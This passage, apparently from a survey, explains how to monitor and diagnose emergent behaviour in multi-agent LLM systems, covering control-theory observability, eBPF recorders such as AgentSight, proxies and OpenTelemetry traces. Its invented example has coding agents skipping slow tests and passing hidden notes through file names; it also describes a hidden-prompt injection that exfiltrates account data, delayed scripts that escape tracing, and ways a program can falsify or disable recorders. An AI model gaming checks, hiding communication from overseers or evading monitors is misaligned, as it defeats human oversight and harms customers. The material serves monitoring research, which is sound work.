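# Observing and Diagnosing Emergent Behaviour in Multi-Agent Systems Not Built to Be Observed

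## What it means to observe a group of agents that was not built to be observed

Observability is the degree to which an outsider can work out a system's internal state, and the interactions inside it, from what the system puts out or records. The term comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. Software engineers later applied it to the records programs keep as they run, and it is now also used for AI agents. An agent here is a program, usually running on a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions over many steps. For example, it reads a request, calls a tool such as a code runner, reads the result and picks the next action. A multi-agent system is several agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not their designers intended it.

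Many groups of agents were not built to be observed. If a company buys two agents from different vendors and sets both to work in the same folder, it has a multi-agent system that nobody designed. Each vendor may keep a decent record of its own agent, but probably nobody records how one agent affects the other, because nobody thought of the pair as a system.

Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the group that nobody instructed any single agent to produce and that nobody can detect from one agent's record. *Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the emergence of collective intelligence more narrowly, as the appearance of new abilities that no single agent can achieve, arising from repeated interaction in a shared environment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does not require a new ability and covers the global structure that local interactions produce when nobody has assigned the agents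 roles. The wider sense is more useful for diagnosis because a harmful group habit need not be an ability. *The CASE Framework* (2026) cites experiments in which populations of 24 to 200 language-model agents played repeated coordination games and settled on shared conventions. The populations also developed collective biases that no individual agent had, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed those biases.

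Experimenters in a simulation have an easier job than most observers because they control the whole environment and can read the messages the agents write to each other in ordinary language. Observation is harder outside the laboratory. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that emergent phenomena among advanced agents are hard to identify, both in theory and in practice, and that discussion of them is therefore quite speculative.

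### A planner, two coders and a reviewer

In an invented example, a company runs four agents to maintain its invoicing program. A planner splits each request into tasks, two coders write the code, and a reviewer accepts or rejects it. All four read and write one file store, and the coders cannot message each other directly. One day the first coder saves a file whose name ends in "reviewer_never_runs_slow_tests". The second coder lists the folder before starting work, as it always does, so the name becomes part of its input. It skips the slow tests too, and later puts a remark of its own in a file name. Within a week the coders regularly leave each other notes in file names, and a rounding error that the slow tests would have caught reaches customers.

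The file store is a shared medium, meaning that several agents can read and write to it and may influence one another through it. *The CASE Framework* uses the term stigmergy for coordination through a shared environment instead of direct messages. The notes also fit the definition of emergent behaviour. Nobody told either coder to open a channel, and the convention becomes visible only when somebody compares their records. The first coder's record contains an odd file name, and the second coder's contains a folder listing followed by a change of habit.

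Suppose the company has set up no special recording. Three records would still exist, because other people needed them for other reasons.

| Default record | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final output (the accepted code) | The rounding error | Who skipped the tests and why; drafts and file names that did not survive into the release |
| The model provider's bill | Total tokens (the chunks of text the provider charges for) per account, perhaps with a dip when the slow tests stop | The content of every message; each agent's share, if the agents use one account |
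| The file store's server log | The time of each read, write and folder listing, with file names | Which agent acted, if all four use one login; what an agent did with a name after reading it |

The server log contains all the notes in plain text, in the file names. An investigator who already suspected the file names would find the notes in minutes. Otherwise, the log would look like a list of files with long names. Even with the notes in hand, the investigator could not show from this log alone that the second coder acted on the first coder's note, because the second coder might have found the same shortcut independently.

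### Logs, metrics, traces and transcripts

Software engineers have standard terms for better records than these. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies common tools for recording what software does, defines a log as a timestamped message from a service or other component. Its sample line gives a time, some identifiers, the page requested and the address the request came from. According to the primer, such lines usually lack context, including where in the program a call came from. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate or, in effect, the provider's bill.

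A span is the timed record of one operation, with a name and some attributes. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one task, linked parent to child. For example, when somebody loads a web page, the request may pass through a gateway, a backend service and a database, and each step gets a span in the same trace. The links depend on context propagation, which means passing an identifier along with each request so that later records can be tied to earlier ones. In a trace of the invoicing case, both coders' spans would be linked under the planner's span, because the planner gave them their tasks, but there would be no direct link between the two coders.

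Agents also produce transcripts. A transcript is an ordered record of one agent's run, including its messages, tool calls, results and, if someone saved it, its written reasoning. It can contain far more information than a trace about why an agent did something. But it covers only one agent, so the second coder's transcript would contain the first coder's file name without showing how the name got there.

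Recording produces the evidence, but it is only part of the work. It often relies on instrumentation, which is code or probes that engineers add to a system to record what it does. Monitoring means reading the records as they arrive, and a runtime monitor is a process that does this and raises an alert or intervenes. Diagnosis begins after something has gone wrong and works backwards to find the cause. It includes failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that caused the failure, and replay, which means running a recorded episode again, often with one step changed, to test what caused the outcome.

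In the invoicing case, recording might mean keeping every save together with the name of the coder that made it. Monitoring might mean an alert on file names above forty characters, which would work if someone had thought of it beforehand. Diagnosis might mean rerunning the second coder's day with the first coder's file under a neutral name, to see whether the second coder still skips the tests. A company can record well and have nothing in place for monitoring or diagnosis.

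### What the outputs allow

OpenTelemetry defines observability as the ability to ask questions about a system from the outside, including unforeseen ones, without knowing its inner workings. This requires developers to have instrumented the application well enough that they can troubleshoot a problem without adding more instrumentation. A group of agents that was not built to be observed does not meet this requirement. Control theory is more useful here because it offers ways to determine what can be recovered from the outputs a system already produces.

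In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined the state of a system as the smallest set of numbers needed at a given moment to predict the system's later behaviour. A system is completely observable if measurements of its output over a finite time determine all of those numbers. Kalman studied linear systems, in which each number in the new state is a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one. He showed that if such a system is observable and its state has n numbers, at most n readings are enough to determine them.

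Let x₁ and x₂ be the tokens, in thousands per hour, that the two coders use. They share an account, so the only record is the sum on the provider's bill, y = x₁ + x₂. Suppose first that neither value changes and the bill is 8 every hour. The pairs (3, 5), (4, 4) and (1, 7) all fit, and another year of bills would not rule out any of them. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) uses the standard term, indistinguishable, for two states from which the system produces the same output at every later time.

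Now suppose the second coder is working through a shrinking backlog, so that x₂ halves each hour while x₁ stays put. The first two bills are

y₀ = x₁ + x₂

y₁ = x₁ + x₂/2

and subtracting one from the other gives x₂ = 2(y₀ − y₁), and so x₁ = 2y₁ − y₀. Bills of 8 and 5.5 mean that the coders began at 3 and 5. Bills of 8 and 6 mean that they began at 4 and 4. Two readings suffice.

The general test for linear systems works the same way. The rule of change is written as a matrix A, so that each new state is A times the old one, and the measurement as a matrix C, so that the output is C times the state. The system is completely observable exactly when the stacked rows of C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ have rank n, meaning that the stack contains n rows none of which is a combination of the others. For the bill, C is (1, 1). If nothing changes, the next row is (1, 1) again and the rank is one. If x₂ halves,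 the next row is (1, ½) and the rank is two.

If both coders halve their use each hour, the second row is (½, ½), half the first, and the coders become inseparable again. The bill can separate them only when they behave differently, so two copies of one model doing similar work would probably be hard to tell apart. The wiring is the same in all these variants, with two coders feeding one bill. *Structural, dynamical and symbolic observability* (Aguirre, Portes and Letellier, 2018) makes the point for networks in general that the layout of connections typically does not settle whether a network is observable, because the behaviour of the nodes and the way they are coupled matter too. So even a correct diagram of which agents connect to which is usually not enough to determine whether the group is observable.

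The recovery also depended on knowing the rule. An observer who knew that one coder's use was halving, but not which coder's, could not tell which coder the 5 belonged to. Nobody has a rule nearly as exact for language-model agents. Noise also makes recovery harder. *Data-Driven Observability Analysis for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2023) notes that the textbook definition of observability is all or nothing, so any difference between two outputs, however small, makes two states distinguishable. In a noisy system, though, even two runs from the same starting point will almost surely differ. In the halving example, an error of up to 500 tokens in each bill can throw the estimate of x₂ off by as much as 2,000.

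Better analysis cannot make up for a missing output. Gilbert (1963) wrote that a system that is not observable has modes of behaviour that cannot be determined by measuring the available outputs. In the unchanging case, that hidden part is the split between the coders. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) proved a broader version for linear systems, showing that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a system that is both completely observable and completely controllable (roughly, reachable by the inputs). The rest of the system could be different without changing the measurements.

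The rank test does not carry over to the invoicing group, because agents are not linear systems and nobody can write the group's state as two numbers, but the idea of indistinguishability still applies. Suppose that in one history the second coder read the note and followed it, and in another it read the note, ignored it and skipped the tests for reasons of its own. If both histories leave the same server log, no method of reading that log can tell them apart. In the token example, even recovering x₁ and x₂ perfectly would reveal nothing about the file names, because the state did not include them. An observer has to decide what the state includes before asking whether the outputs determine it, and with emergent behaviour the relevant quantity is often one that nobody had listed.

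### Recording from inside and from outside

If the existing outputs contain too little information, engineers can add new ones, at least for future runs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, groups the ways of doing this by where the recording happens.

Integrated instrumentation records activity from inside the agents' own software. It uses wrappers (code placed around a function to record each call) or callbacks and hooks (points where the software lets extra code run). *$A^2E$* (2026) describes an auditing engine that works this way. The engine attaches to execution points already exposed by the agent framework, the library on which developers build the agent, so they don't have to write code for each agent to report its own execution. One layer detects an activity and translates it from the framework's format, the next interprets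 it, and the last writes a span with its time and place in the hierarchy. Each framework needs its own adapter.

Boundary interception records agents' activity from outside their software, at the network, the operating system, a gateway or a tool's interface, so it needs no change to their code.

The invoicing case shows the difference. A wrapper around the coders' save function could record that the second coder, on a given task, listed the folder and saved a certain file two steps later, which is close to what an investigator would want. But the wrapper covers only the calls that somebody wrapped. If a coder writes a script that saves files directly, the wrapper doesn't record those saves. A gateway in front of the file store would catch them along with all the others, provided they had to pass through it. The gateway receives only a connection and a request, though, so an investigator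 would need further evidence to work out which agent was behind it and on what task.

### Where the views part

Researchers and engineers hold four broad views on where the evidence should come from. Some would record agents from outside their own software, at boundaries that every agent has to cross, whatever framework it runs on. Others would record inside the software, where each record can carry the agent's identity, its task and perhaps its reasoning. A third group would measure the agents as a whole, starting from the question in Riedl (2025), *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, of when a set of agents is an integrated collective rather than a mere collection. A fourth argues that developers must design recording in before deployment, because nobody can create the missing records later. These groups disagree about whether investigators can join events from different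 agents into one causal account, whether a monitor can catch collective behaviour while it is happening, and whether anyone can find the cause of a failure afterwards. They also disagree about the best-documented real case, in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. They draw different conclusions from it and differ above all on how much of the attack investigators managed to reconstruct.

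## The view that agents are best recorded from outside their own software

A company that buys two agents from different vendors usually cannot add recording code to them, because the vendors keep their code closed. But the company does control the computer the agents run on. An agent has to go through the operating system to open a file and through the network to query a remote model. Supporters of boundary interception would record at those two places and leave the agents' software unchanged.

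*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes this case in detail. Agent frameworks keep changing, so recording code written for them needs constant repair. It also misses files that an agent saves through a script of its own, as with the coder's script that went around the wrapper. System calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel (the core of the operating system), change much more slowly, and even the agent's own script has to make them to save a file. Recording inside the agent also depends on the agent's cooperation, and an agent that has gone wrong cannot be relied on to cooperate.

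The argument for recording from outside is probably stronger for groups than for single agents. One recorder on the machine records every agent running there, from any vendor, in one format and with timestamps from one clock. Nobody has to foresee that two agents will affect each other in order to have records of both.

### From DTrace to eBPF

Engineers at Sun Microsystems had a similar problem with ordinary software twenty years earlier. Cantrill, Shapiro and Leventhal (2004) noted in *Dynamic Instrumentation of Production Systems* that companies increasingly combined off-the-shelf components in ways their developers had not anticipated. The available tools mostly examined one process at a time, so they were little help with faults of the whole system. Some also required a restart, which was unacceptable for a live business.

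DTrace lets an engineer insert probes into a running system, including its kernel, and remove them afterwards. On one type of processor, for example, it replaces an instruction at the start of a function with a jump to the recording code. Even small systems had about 30,000 such points, and a probe added no overhead until someone switched it on. The recording code runs in a small virtual machine that permits only forward jumps, so it cannot loop forever and freeze the kernel. DTrace also counts the records it drops, so readers can tell when there is a gap.

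On Linux, eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) now does much the same job, although it grew out of a tool for inspecting network packets, not DTrace. An engineer writes a small program and attaches it to an event in the kernel, such as the start of a process, or to a function in an ordinary program. Before the program loads, a verifier in the kernel checks that it will finish and that it accesses only memory it is allowed to. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, compared five ways of recording kernel activity and judged eBPF the only one that combined low overhead, wide coverage and little risk of crashing the machine. Linux's older audit facility, auditd, did worse because its developers had built it for debugging and targeted audits, not for continuous recording of everything.

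### How AgentSight records an agent

AgentSight uses eBPF to collect one stream of messages between the agent and its model and another of what then happens on the machine.

The first stream is the traffic between an agent and its model provider. This traffic is encrypted, so copying it from the network yields mostly unreadable bytes. The agent's program passes its text to an encryption library before sending it, and receives the decrypted reply from the same library. AgentSight attaches probes to the two functions that do this, SSL_write and SSL_read, and copies the plain text there. Models often send replies in small pieces, which a separate program outside the kernel puts back together.

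A second set of probes records system activity, including new processes, opened files and network connections. A busy machine produces far too many of these events to keep, so AgentSight builds a tree of the agent and its descendant processes, and uses a filter in the kernel to discard events from any other process.

AgentSight then matches the streams. It treats an action as the likely result of a model's reply if the action comes from the agent's process or a descendant, follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and has text from the reply, such as a file name or a command, in its system call arguments. Timing is the weakest of these clues, since unrelated events can also be close together. Finally, AgentSight passes the merged trace to a second language model, which is instructed to act as a security analyst and returns a written judgement and a confidence score.

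This would record the coders' notes much better than the file store's server log does. The first coder's model sends a reply telling it to save a file whose name ends in "reviewer_never_runs_slow_tests", and a moment later the coder's process opens that file. When the second coder lists the folder, its next request to the model includes the listing, with the note's name in it. An investigator who searched the captured traffic for the phrase would find it in both coders' exchanges with the model. The model's next reply to the second coder might also mention the note, but if that coder skipped the tests without comment, the investigator still wouldn't know whether the note had influenced it.

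### The case studies and the overhead

Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases. In the first, they told a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt instructed the agent to send a file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server, as if this were a step in the build. AgentSight recorded the chain from the page to the transfer and merged 521 events into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score, on the grounds that the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal.

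In the second case, a research agent running on GPT-4o mini repeatedly called a web search tool with the same incorrect arguments and got an error each time. AgentSight's monitors detected the unusual consumption, and the second model traced it to the repeated tool error. A logger inside the agent's framework would probably have caught this too, because every failing call went through the framework.

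The third case, in which six coding agents worked on one software project, is the most relevant to groups. AgentSight produced 3,153 events after merging. The agent writing the user interface and the agent running tests sometimes delayed each other, partly because each needed files the other had locked, and they retried many times. Zheng and colleagues report that the team developed some emergent coordination, but don't describe it. They conclude that clearer roles could save time and tokens, but don't report running the team again with clearer roles. They also argue that application-level monitoring could not have shown these dynamics across processes, but give no application-level record of the same run for comparison. All three cases show that the method can work, but with one example of each, nobody can estimate how often it would miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

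To measure how much AgentSight slows an agent, Zheng and colleagues ran each of three tasks in Claude Code, a coding agent, three times with AgentSight and three times without it. AgentSight increased the time to read and summarise a code repository from 127.98 to 132.33 seconds (3.4%), to write code from 22.54 to 23.64 seconds (4.9%), and to compile from 92.40 to 92.72 seconds (0.4%). The "less than 3%" in their abstract is the average, 2.9%, and two of the three tasks exceeded it. Three runs are very few, because the agent waits on a remote model whose response time varies. But Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, measured AgentSight again over five runs of similar tasks and found slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%. The individual figures varied considerably, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of a few per cent.

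Recording can add more overhead when a program creates many files. Houssel and colleagues used probes at the kernel's security checks to record file creation in a test that wrote 50,000 files. This added between 7% and 13% to processor time, depending on the type of probe. The overhead would rarely be noticeable for a coding agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

### What AgentSight had become by 2026

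The research prototype is now a tool that anyone can install. The documentation for *agentsight 1.0.29*, released by the open-source group eunomia-bpf, describes a live ranking of running agents, a command that records a session into a database, and reports on prompts, tokens, processes and files. The tool works with Claude Code, Gemini CLI and several others, and can export the model calls it captures as OpenTelemetry spans, so users can view outside records alongside those from instrumented software.

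The documentation also shows that the outside interfaces are less uniform than the original argument suggests. Claude Code's program file includes its own copy of an encryption library, so a probe on the system's shared library captures nothing from it. AgentSight has to find the right functions inside each such program. AgentSight cannot trace Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, through eBPF. Cursor mostly runs on macOS or Windows, handles encryption in a helper process, and exchanges data in a format from which AgentSight cannot extract model calls.

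For Cursor, AgentSight reads the session files that the editor writes. In the quick start for eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 0.2.25*, an earlier release, users started the live view with administrator rights and eBPF probes. The newer release can use session files to run that view without either, including on Windows and macOS. This makes it much easier to use, but the evidence for agents observed this way is their own record, which supporters of outside recording set out to avoid. System calls seem to be the stable interface that Zheng and colleagues describe, but where a program handles plain text depends on how its developers built it.

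### Following an effect through a file

AgentSight's reliance on the process tree has another limit, which matters a great deal for agents that share files. Bao and colleagues describe an attack in which an agent writes a malicious script and schedules it to run an hour later. The system's scheduler then runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. AgentSight cannot link this connection to the model reply that led to it, because the scheduler is not a descendant of the agent and the delay is far longer than AgentSight's half-second window.

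Bao and colleagues' own tool, AgentLoupe, labels each model interaction with a number, attaches the number to the process, and copies it to any file the process writes. A process that later opens the file picks up the number. In the scheduler attack, AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the original interaction. It also linked two separate agent sessions after the first had written a harmful instruction into a file that the second loaded as guidance. AgentLoupe slowed the test tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often the labels spread too far or fail to spread.

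Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, tested something close to the invoicing case. A script started by an agent wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script later read it. Both versions of Agent-Warden, their eBPF recorder, rebuilt the chain in all 30 of their respective runs on each of two kinds of machine. Langfuse, which records what developers have instrumented inside an application, had no trace of what followed the file being written, because nothing carried its identifier through the file. The test used a predefined chain of events, so it shows that the mechanism works reliably but doesn't show how well it would work on agents left to themselves. Agent-Warden doesn't record prompts, and it can lose its labels when the machine runs short of memory or restarts.

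Judging by their published rules, neither Agent-Warden nor AgentLoupe would link the coders' notes. The second coder never opens the first coder's file, because it gets the message from the file's name when it lists the folder. Agent-Warden passes a label on when a process reads data from a labelled file, and AgentLoupe does so when a process opens one. A developer could extend the rule to folders, but then any agent that listed the folder would inherit labels from everyone who had ever saved a file there. Bao and colleagues call this kind of runaway spread "dependency explosion". It would link nearly all the agents to one another, and the investigator couldn't tell which link mattered.

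### Proxies, gateways and audit logs

Three other sources sit outside the agents' software and need no probes in the kernel.

A proxy in front of the model provider receives each request, records it and passes it on. Some agents have a setting for the model's address, which the company can change to the proxy's. Otherwise the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and the agents' machines have to accept its certificate. The proxy in *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, decrypts web requests and recovers their addresses and full contents, but its reviewing model gets only the destination of other connections. Programs can also bypass a proxy. *ShieldNet* (2026) had to block QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic that its proxy did not handle, to keep desktop agents from doing so during data collection.

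A gateway in front of the tools records what agents ask their tools to do. Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an MCP server gives the agent a list of tools with descriptions and input formats, which the agent calls by name with arguments. These messages are much easier to read than system calls. But agents usually also have built-in tools, such as a command line and a file reader, and calls to these don't pass through an MCP server.

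The third source is the audit log of a shared service. The file store's server log is a simple example. An audit log covers any agent that uses the service, including agents on machines the company doesn't control. If the company gives each agent a separate login, the log also shows which agent acted. This change takes little work and is probably the first one to make.

| Source | First coder saves the note | Second coder lists the folder | Main gap |
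|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy in front of the model | The model's reply with the file name, and any reasoning the provider returns | The listing, inside the next request to the model | Whether the save happened; anything a script did without consulting the model |
| Gateway in front of the tools | The call to the save tool, with the name and contents | The call to the listing tool, and the names it returned | Saves and listings through the agents' built-in tools |
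| File store's audit log, with separate logins | The name, the time and the coder's login | The time and the coder's login, perhaps without the names | Why either coder acted; the model's part in it |

A company that can neither decrypt agents' traffic nor reach their machines can still learn something from the encrypted traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unauthorised agents on company computers, reviews research on this. One team inferred the topic of 53% of an assistant's replies from the lengths of the encrypted pieces. Another method identified which agent had produced a stretch of traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 means no misses or false matches. These methods need a trained model for each agent and provider, give only probable answers, and do not tie traffic to a particular process or user. They might show that two coding agents were at work, but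 not that one had left the other a note.

### Events without a purpose

The most common objection to kernel records is that they show what an agent did but not why. A file save looks the same whether the agent is doing its job or leaving a message for another agent. In their survey, Wang and colleagues include model interactions and communication between agents among the things an agent log needs to record, but a list of system calls contains neither in readable form.

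King and colleagues measured how much this matters for catching attacks. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some with planted attacks, and tested ten detectors on three sets of evidence: kernel events, application records (the prompt, the transcript and the list of tools), and both together. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random malicious session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For attacks in which a tool copied credentials into a log, the average score was 0.976 with kernel events and 0.586 with application records, because the theft never appeared in the transcript. For attacks that slipped false references into the material an agent retrieved, the average was 0.703 with kernel events and 0.906 with application records. Using both together scored highest on 11 of the 12 types of attack.

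So the objection is right about kernel events on their own, and it applies in full to Agent-Warden. It has less force against AgentSight or a model proxy, which also record from outside but capture the prompts and replies that made up much of King and colleagues' application evidence. But each of their sessions had a single agent in its own container, so it was already clear which agent had caused each event. Four agents sharing a file store would be a harder test, and an odd file name passed between cooperating agents is much harder to detect than stolen credentials.

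### What happens on somebody else's machine

When a model runs on a provider's hardware, an outside observer at the company sees only the request, the reply, and whatever the provider chooses to return about the computation in between. If the provider also runs the agent's tools, the observer sees even less, because saving a file on the provider's machines doesn't involve the kernel on the company's machines. *Detecting Shadow AI* treats agents that run entirely in the cloud as out of reach for a recorder on an employee's computer.

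A recorder on the host can observe containers more easily because they share the host's kernel, and AgentSight can record agents inside them. For a fully hosted agent, the company has to rely on the logs of whatever shared services the agent uses, or ask the provider. This is a bigger problem in multi-agent systems, where one hosted agent among four may be enough to prevent the company from reconstructing what happened.

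### Privileges and gaps in the record

Loading eBPF probes requires administrator rights. Many companies have these rights on their own servers but not on a rented platform, and a security team may reasonably hesitate to install a program that can read every other program's traffic. The agents don't need these rights. AgentSight's record command runs the agent as an ordinary user and gives only the probes higher privileges. This matters because an agent that controlled the kernel could switch off the recorder. Cui and colleagues explicitly assume that their agents have not gained this control.

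A hostile program can falsify some of what probes record at the boundaries, although Zheng and colleagues describe them as tamper-proof. Houssel and colleagues point out that many system calls take a pointer, the address of some data in the program's own memory. The program can change that data after a probe has read it and before the kernel uses it, so that the record shows a harmless file name while the kernel opens a different file. In the Linux version they examined, 282 of 407 system calls (69%) took at least one such pointer. Probes at the kernel's later security checks resist this attack better.

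Recorders can also lose events under heavy load, without any attack. Houssel and colleagues stress-tested five open-source tools that track the history of files and processes. The four that built a graph of events lost 90% to 100% of the events in most tests, while the fifth, which only wrote out the raw stream, lost none. They did not test AgentSight, and its early filtering should reduce such losses. Still, an investigator who finds no record of the second coder listing the folder should check whether the recorder was dropping events that day before concluding that the listing never happened.

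### The cost of keeping plain-text prompts

Agents encrypt their traffic to protect it, but AgentSight and a decrypting proxy both keep a readable copy. For the invoicing group, that copy could include customers' names and amounts owed, unpublished code, and whatever employees typed into their requests. eunomia-bpf warns that the captured data can include prompts, responses, file paths and request headers, and tells users to treat the databases as sensitive. Headers often contain the key to the model account, so anyone who stole the recording might also be able to use the account.

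A model proxy gathers all of this in one place for every agent in the company. AgentSight makes another copy when it sends the merged trace to a second model for analysis. If an outside provider runs that model, checking the agents for leaks means sending their private traffic to another firm.

Where the recording is saved also matters. By default, AgentSight's record command saves its database in the folder where the user runs it. Suppose an engineer at the invoicing company runs it in the coders' shared folder. The second coder lists that folder before every task, so the database's name becomes part of its input. Unless the file's permissions prevent it, the second coder could also open the recording and read the first coder's prompts. This would give the coders a much wider channel than file names. The company can avoid this by keeping the recording on storage that the agents cannot reach,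 deleting prompts after a set period, and logging who reads them.

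## The view that recording should be added inside the agents' software

Suppose the invoicing company's planner, coders and reviewer all run inside one Python program. Several frameworks work this way, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives LangChain and CrewAI as examples. All the agents then appear to the kernel as a single process, so a process tree cannot separate one coder from the other. The framework's code can distinguish them because it selects which agent runs next, assembles the prompt and hands over the task.

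Supporters of recording inside the agents' software argue that this software already holds the context a record needs. When a coding agent saves a file, the program around it has the agent's name, task, prompt and plan as ordinary variables, and a few lines of code can copy them into one record. An outside recorder has to work out the same connections from timing and matching text. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) makes this objection to AgentSight, an outside recorder, arguing that it gives only a limited causal link between what an agent infers and what the machine executes. The paper overstates the problem when it describes such tools as largely blind to an agent's intent, since AgentSight does capture prompts and replies. But AgentSight has to guess which reply led to which action, which is usually unnecessary when the recording code is inside the agent's software.

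Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025), in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, also argue for recording inside the software because agents in a group delegate, check and reassign work as they go, so a diagram drawn beforehand may not match what happens in a run. They want the software to record tool calls, model calls and messages between agents automatically, so that an investigator can reconstruct the path the group took.

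### Adding the recording without rewriting the agents

In Python, a function's name is a label that the program looks up when it makes a call. Code that runs at start-up can move the label to a new function, the wrapper, which makes a record, calls the original function and passes on its result. The rest of the program goes on using the same name. AgentTrace, a Python package, does this to each public method of an agent (the functions that other code may call). Its wrapper goes through these steps:

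1. It gives the call a new span identifier, and a trace identifier that is either new or carried over from the call above.
2. It writes a start record with the names of the agent and the method and a summary of the arguments.
3. It calls the original method.
4. If the reply contains a marked-off stretch of reasoning, it cuts that out and records it separately.
5. It writes a completion record with the duration and a summary of the result, and returns the result. If the method failed, it records the error and raises it again.

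A decorator does the same job for a single function. The developer adds a short line above the function in the source code, and Python wraps the function when the program loads. This takes some editing, but it lets the developer pick the functions that matter. A callback works only where the framework offers one, for example before and after each tool call.

Automatic instrumentation uses ready-made wrappers for popular libraries. AgentTrace relies on OpenTelemetry's wrappers for libraries that make web requests, query databases and use caches. A developer switches them on once, and every agent in the program that uses those libraries produces records.

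Increasingly, the framework's own developers do this work. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) reports that Pydantic AI, Microsoft Agent Framework, AWS Strands and Spring AI now produce OpenTelemetry records directly. Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, regards many of the older wrappers as partly a workaround for frameworks that didn't. Finished agents are also gaining built-in recording. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched a public beta of trace export in October 2026, which also covers its Managed Agents service. This could partly fill the gap left by hosted agents, although the provider still determines what the spans contain.

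### The invoicing group as a span tree

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes the usual layout of an agent's trace. An `invoke_agent` span sits at the top, and below it are a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The table below applies this layout to one invented request to the invoicing group. All twelve spans share the trace identifier `a41f`, and times are in seconds from the start.

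| Span | Parent | Operation | Start | End | Tokens in / out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | none | invoke_agent planner | 0.0 | 88.0 | |
| 02 | 01 | chat | 0.2 | 5.2 | 1,800 / 300 |
| 03 | 01 | invoke_agent coder_1 | 5.5 | 38.0 | |
| 04 | 03 | chat | 5.7 | 17.7 | 3,000 / 500 |
| 05 | 03 | execute_tool save_file | 17.9 | 18.0 | |
| 06 | 03 | chat | 18.2 | 37.8 | 3,600 / 900 |
| 07 | 01 | invoke_agent coder_2 | 38.2 | 66.0 | |
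| 08 | 07 | execute_tool list_folder | 38.3 | 38.4 | |
| 09 | 07 | chat | 38.6 | 56.6 | 3,200 / 800 |
| 10 | 07 | execute_tool run_tests | 56.8 | 65.8 | |
| 11 | 01 | invoke_agent reviewer | 66.2 | 87.5 | |
| 12 | 11 | chat | 66.4 | 87.3 | 5,000 / 200 |

The parent column makes this a tree. Span 05 belongs to span 03, which belongs to span 01, so the first coder saved a file while working on something the planner had given it. The table also shows how many tokens each coder used, which the provider's bill did not. The chat spans under the first coder add up to 8,000 tokens and those under the second to 4,000, and calculating these totals doesn't require knowing how either coder's use changes over time.

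The coders' notes are much harder to find. The first coder saves its file in span 05 and the second lists the folder in span 08, but these spans are on different branches because no identifier passes through the folder. An engineer who knew that the full tests take four minutes might notice that span 10 lasted only nine seconds, but the tree would show only that span 10 came after the listing.

By default, the file name would be missing. OpenTelemetry explains that agents' telemetry normally leaves out prompts and tool arguments, because they can contain sensitive data, and keeps only details such as model names, token counts and durations. With those settings, the company would have a neat tree but less evidence of the notes than the file store's plain server log provides. Switching on content capture would record the names, but with the same privacy risks as AgentSight's plain-text copies.

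A span's position in the trace tree mostly reflects how one agent called another. In an example from Sentry's *AI Agent Observability*, a research agent hands work to a writing agent through a tool call, so the writing agent's span sits beneath that call. In another framework, the two spans might sit side by side under a coordinator. An investigator needs to know how the framework hands over work before inferring from the tree which agent influenced which.

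### AgentTrace and its three kinds of record

AgentTrace sorts records into three kinds, which AlSayyad and colleagues call surfaces. Operational records cover the agent's method calls, with their arguments, results and durations. Cognitive records cover its exchanges with the model, including prompts, replies, plans and any written reasoning. Contextual records cover its interactions with outside systems, such as the address of a web request or the number of rows a database returned.

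Every record has the same outer fields: an identifier, a record type, a timestamp, and the trace and span identifiers. When the first coder saved its note, AgentTrace could link the model's reply that triggered the save call, the call itself, and the resulting web request to the file store. An investigator could then read the coder's stated reason next to its action, whereas a kernel event alone would not include the reason.

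"Cognitive" is too strong a name for the second kind, which contains only text that the model wrote. AgentTrace looks for markers, tags or named fields in the model's reply and copies the text it finds there. If the provider doesn't return the reasoning, or the agent acts without comment, AgentTrace has nothing to extract.

The coverage of files is also limited. AlSayyad and colleagues list file systems among the things that contextual records cover, but the automatic wrappers they describe are for web, database and cache libraries. Those wrappers could catch a request if the coders reach the file store over the web, but a plain write to a shared disk would probably need its own wrapper.

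AlSayyad and colleagues claim "minimal overhead" but report no measurements of it. They base this on the design, in which a successful call usually produces two records and the program sends records in batches in the background. They also report no test in which AgentTrace found a fault or an attack, and no run with several agents. The paper therefore supports the claim that one package can collect the three kinds of record in one format, but it gives no evidence about how often the records would be complete or whether they would help an investigator reach the right answer.

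### Injecting faults with llmmas-otel

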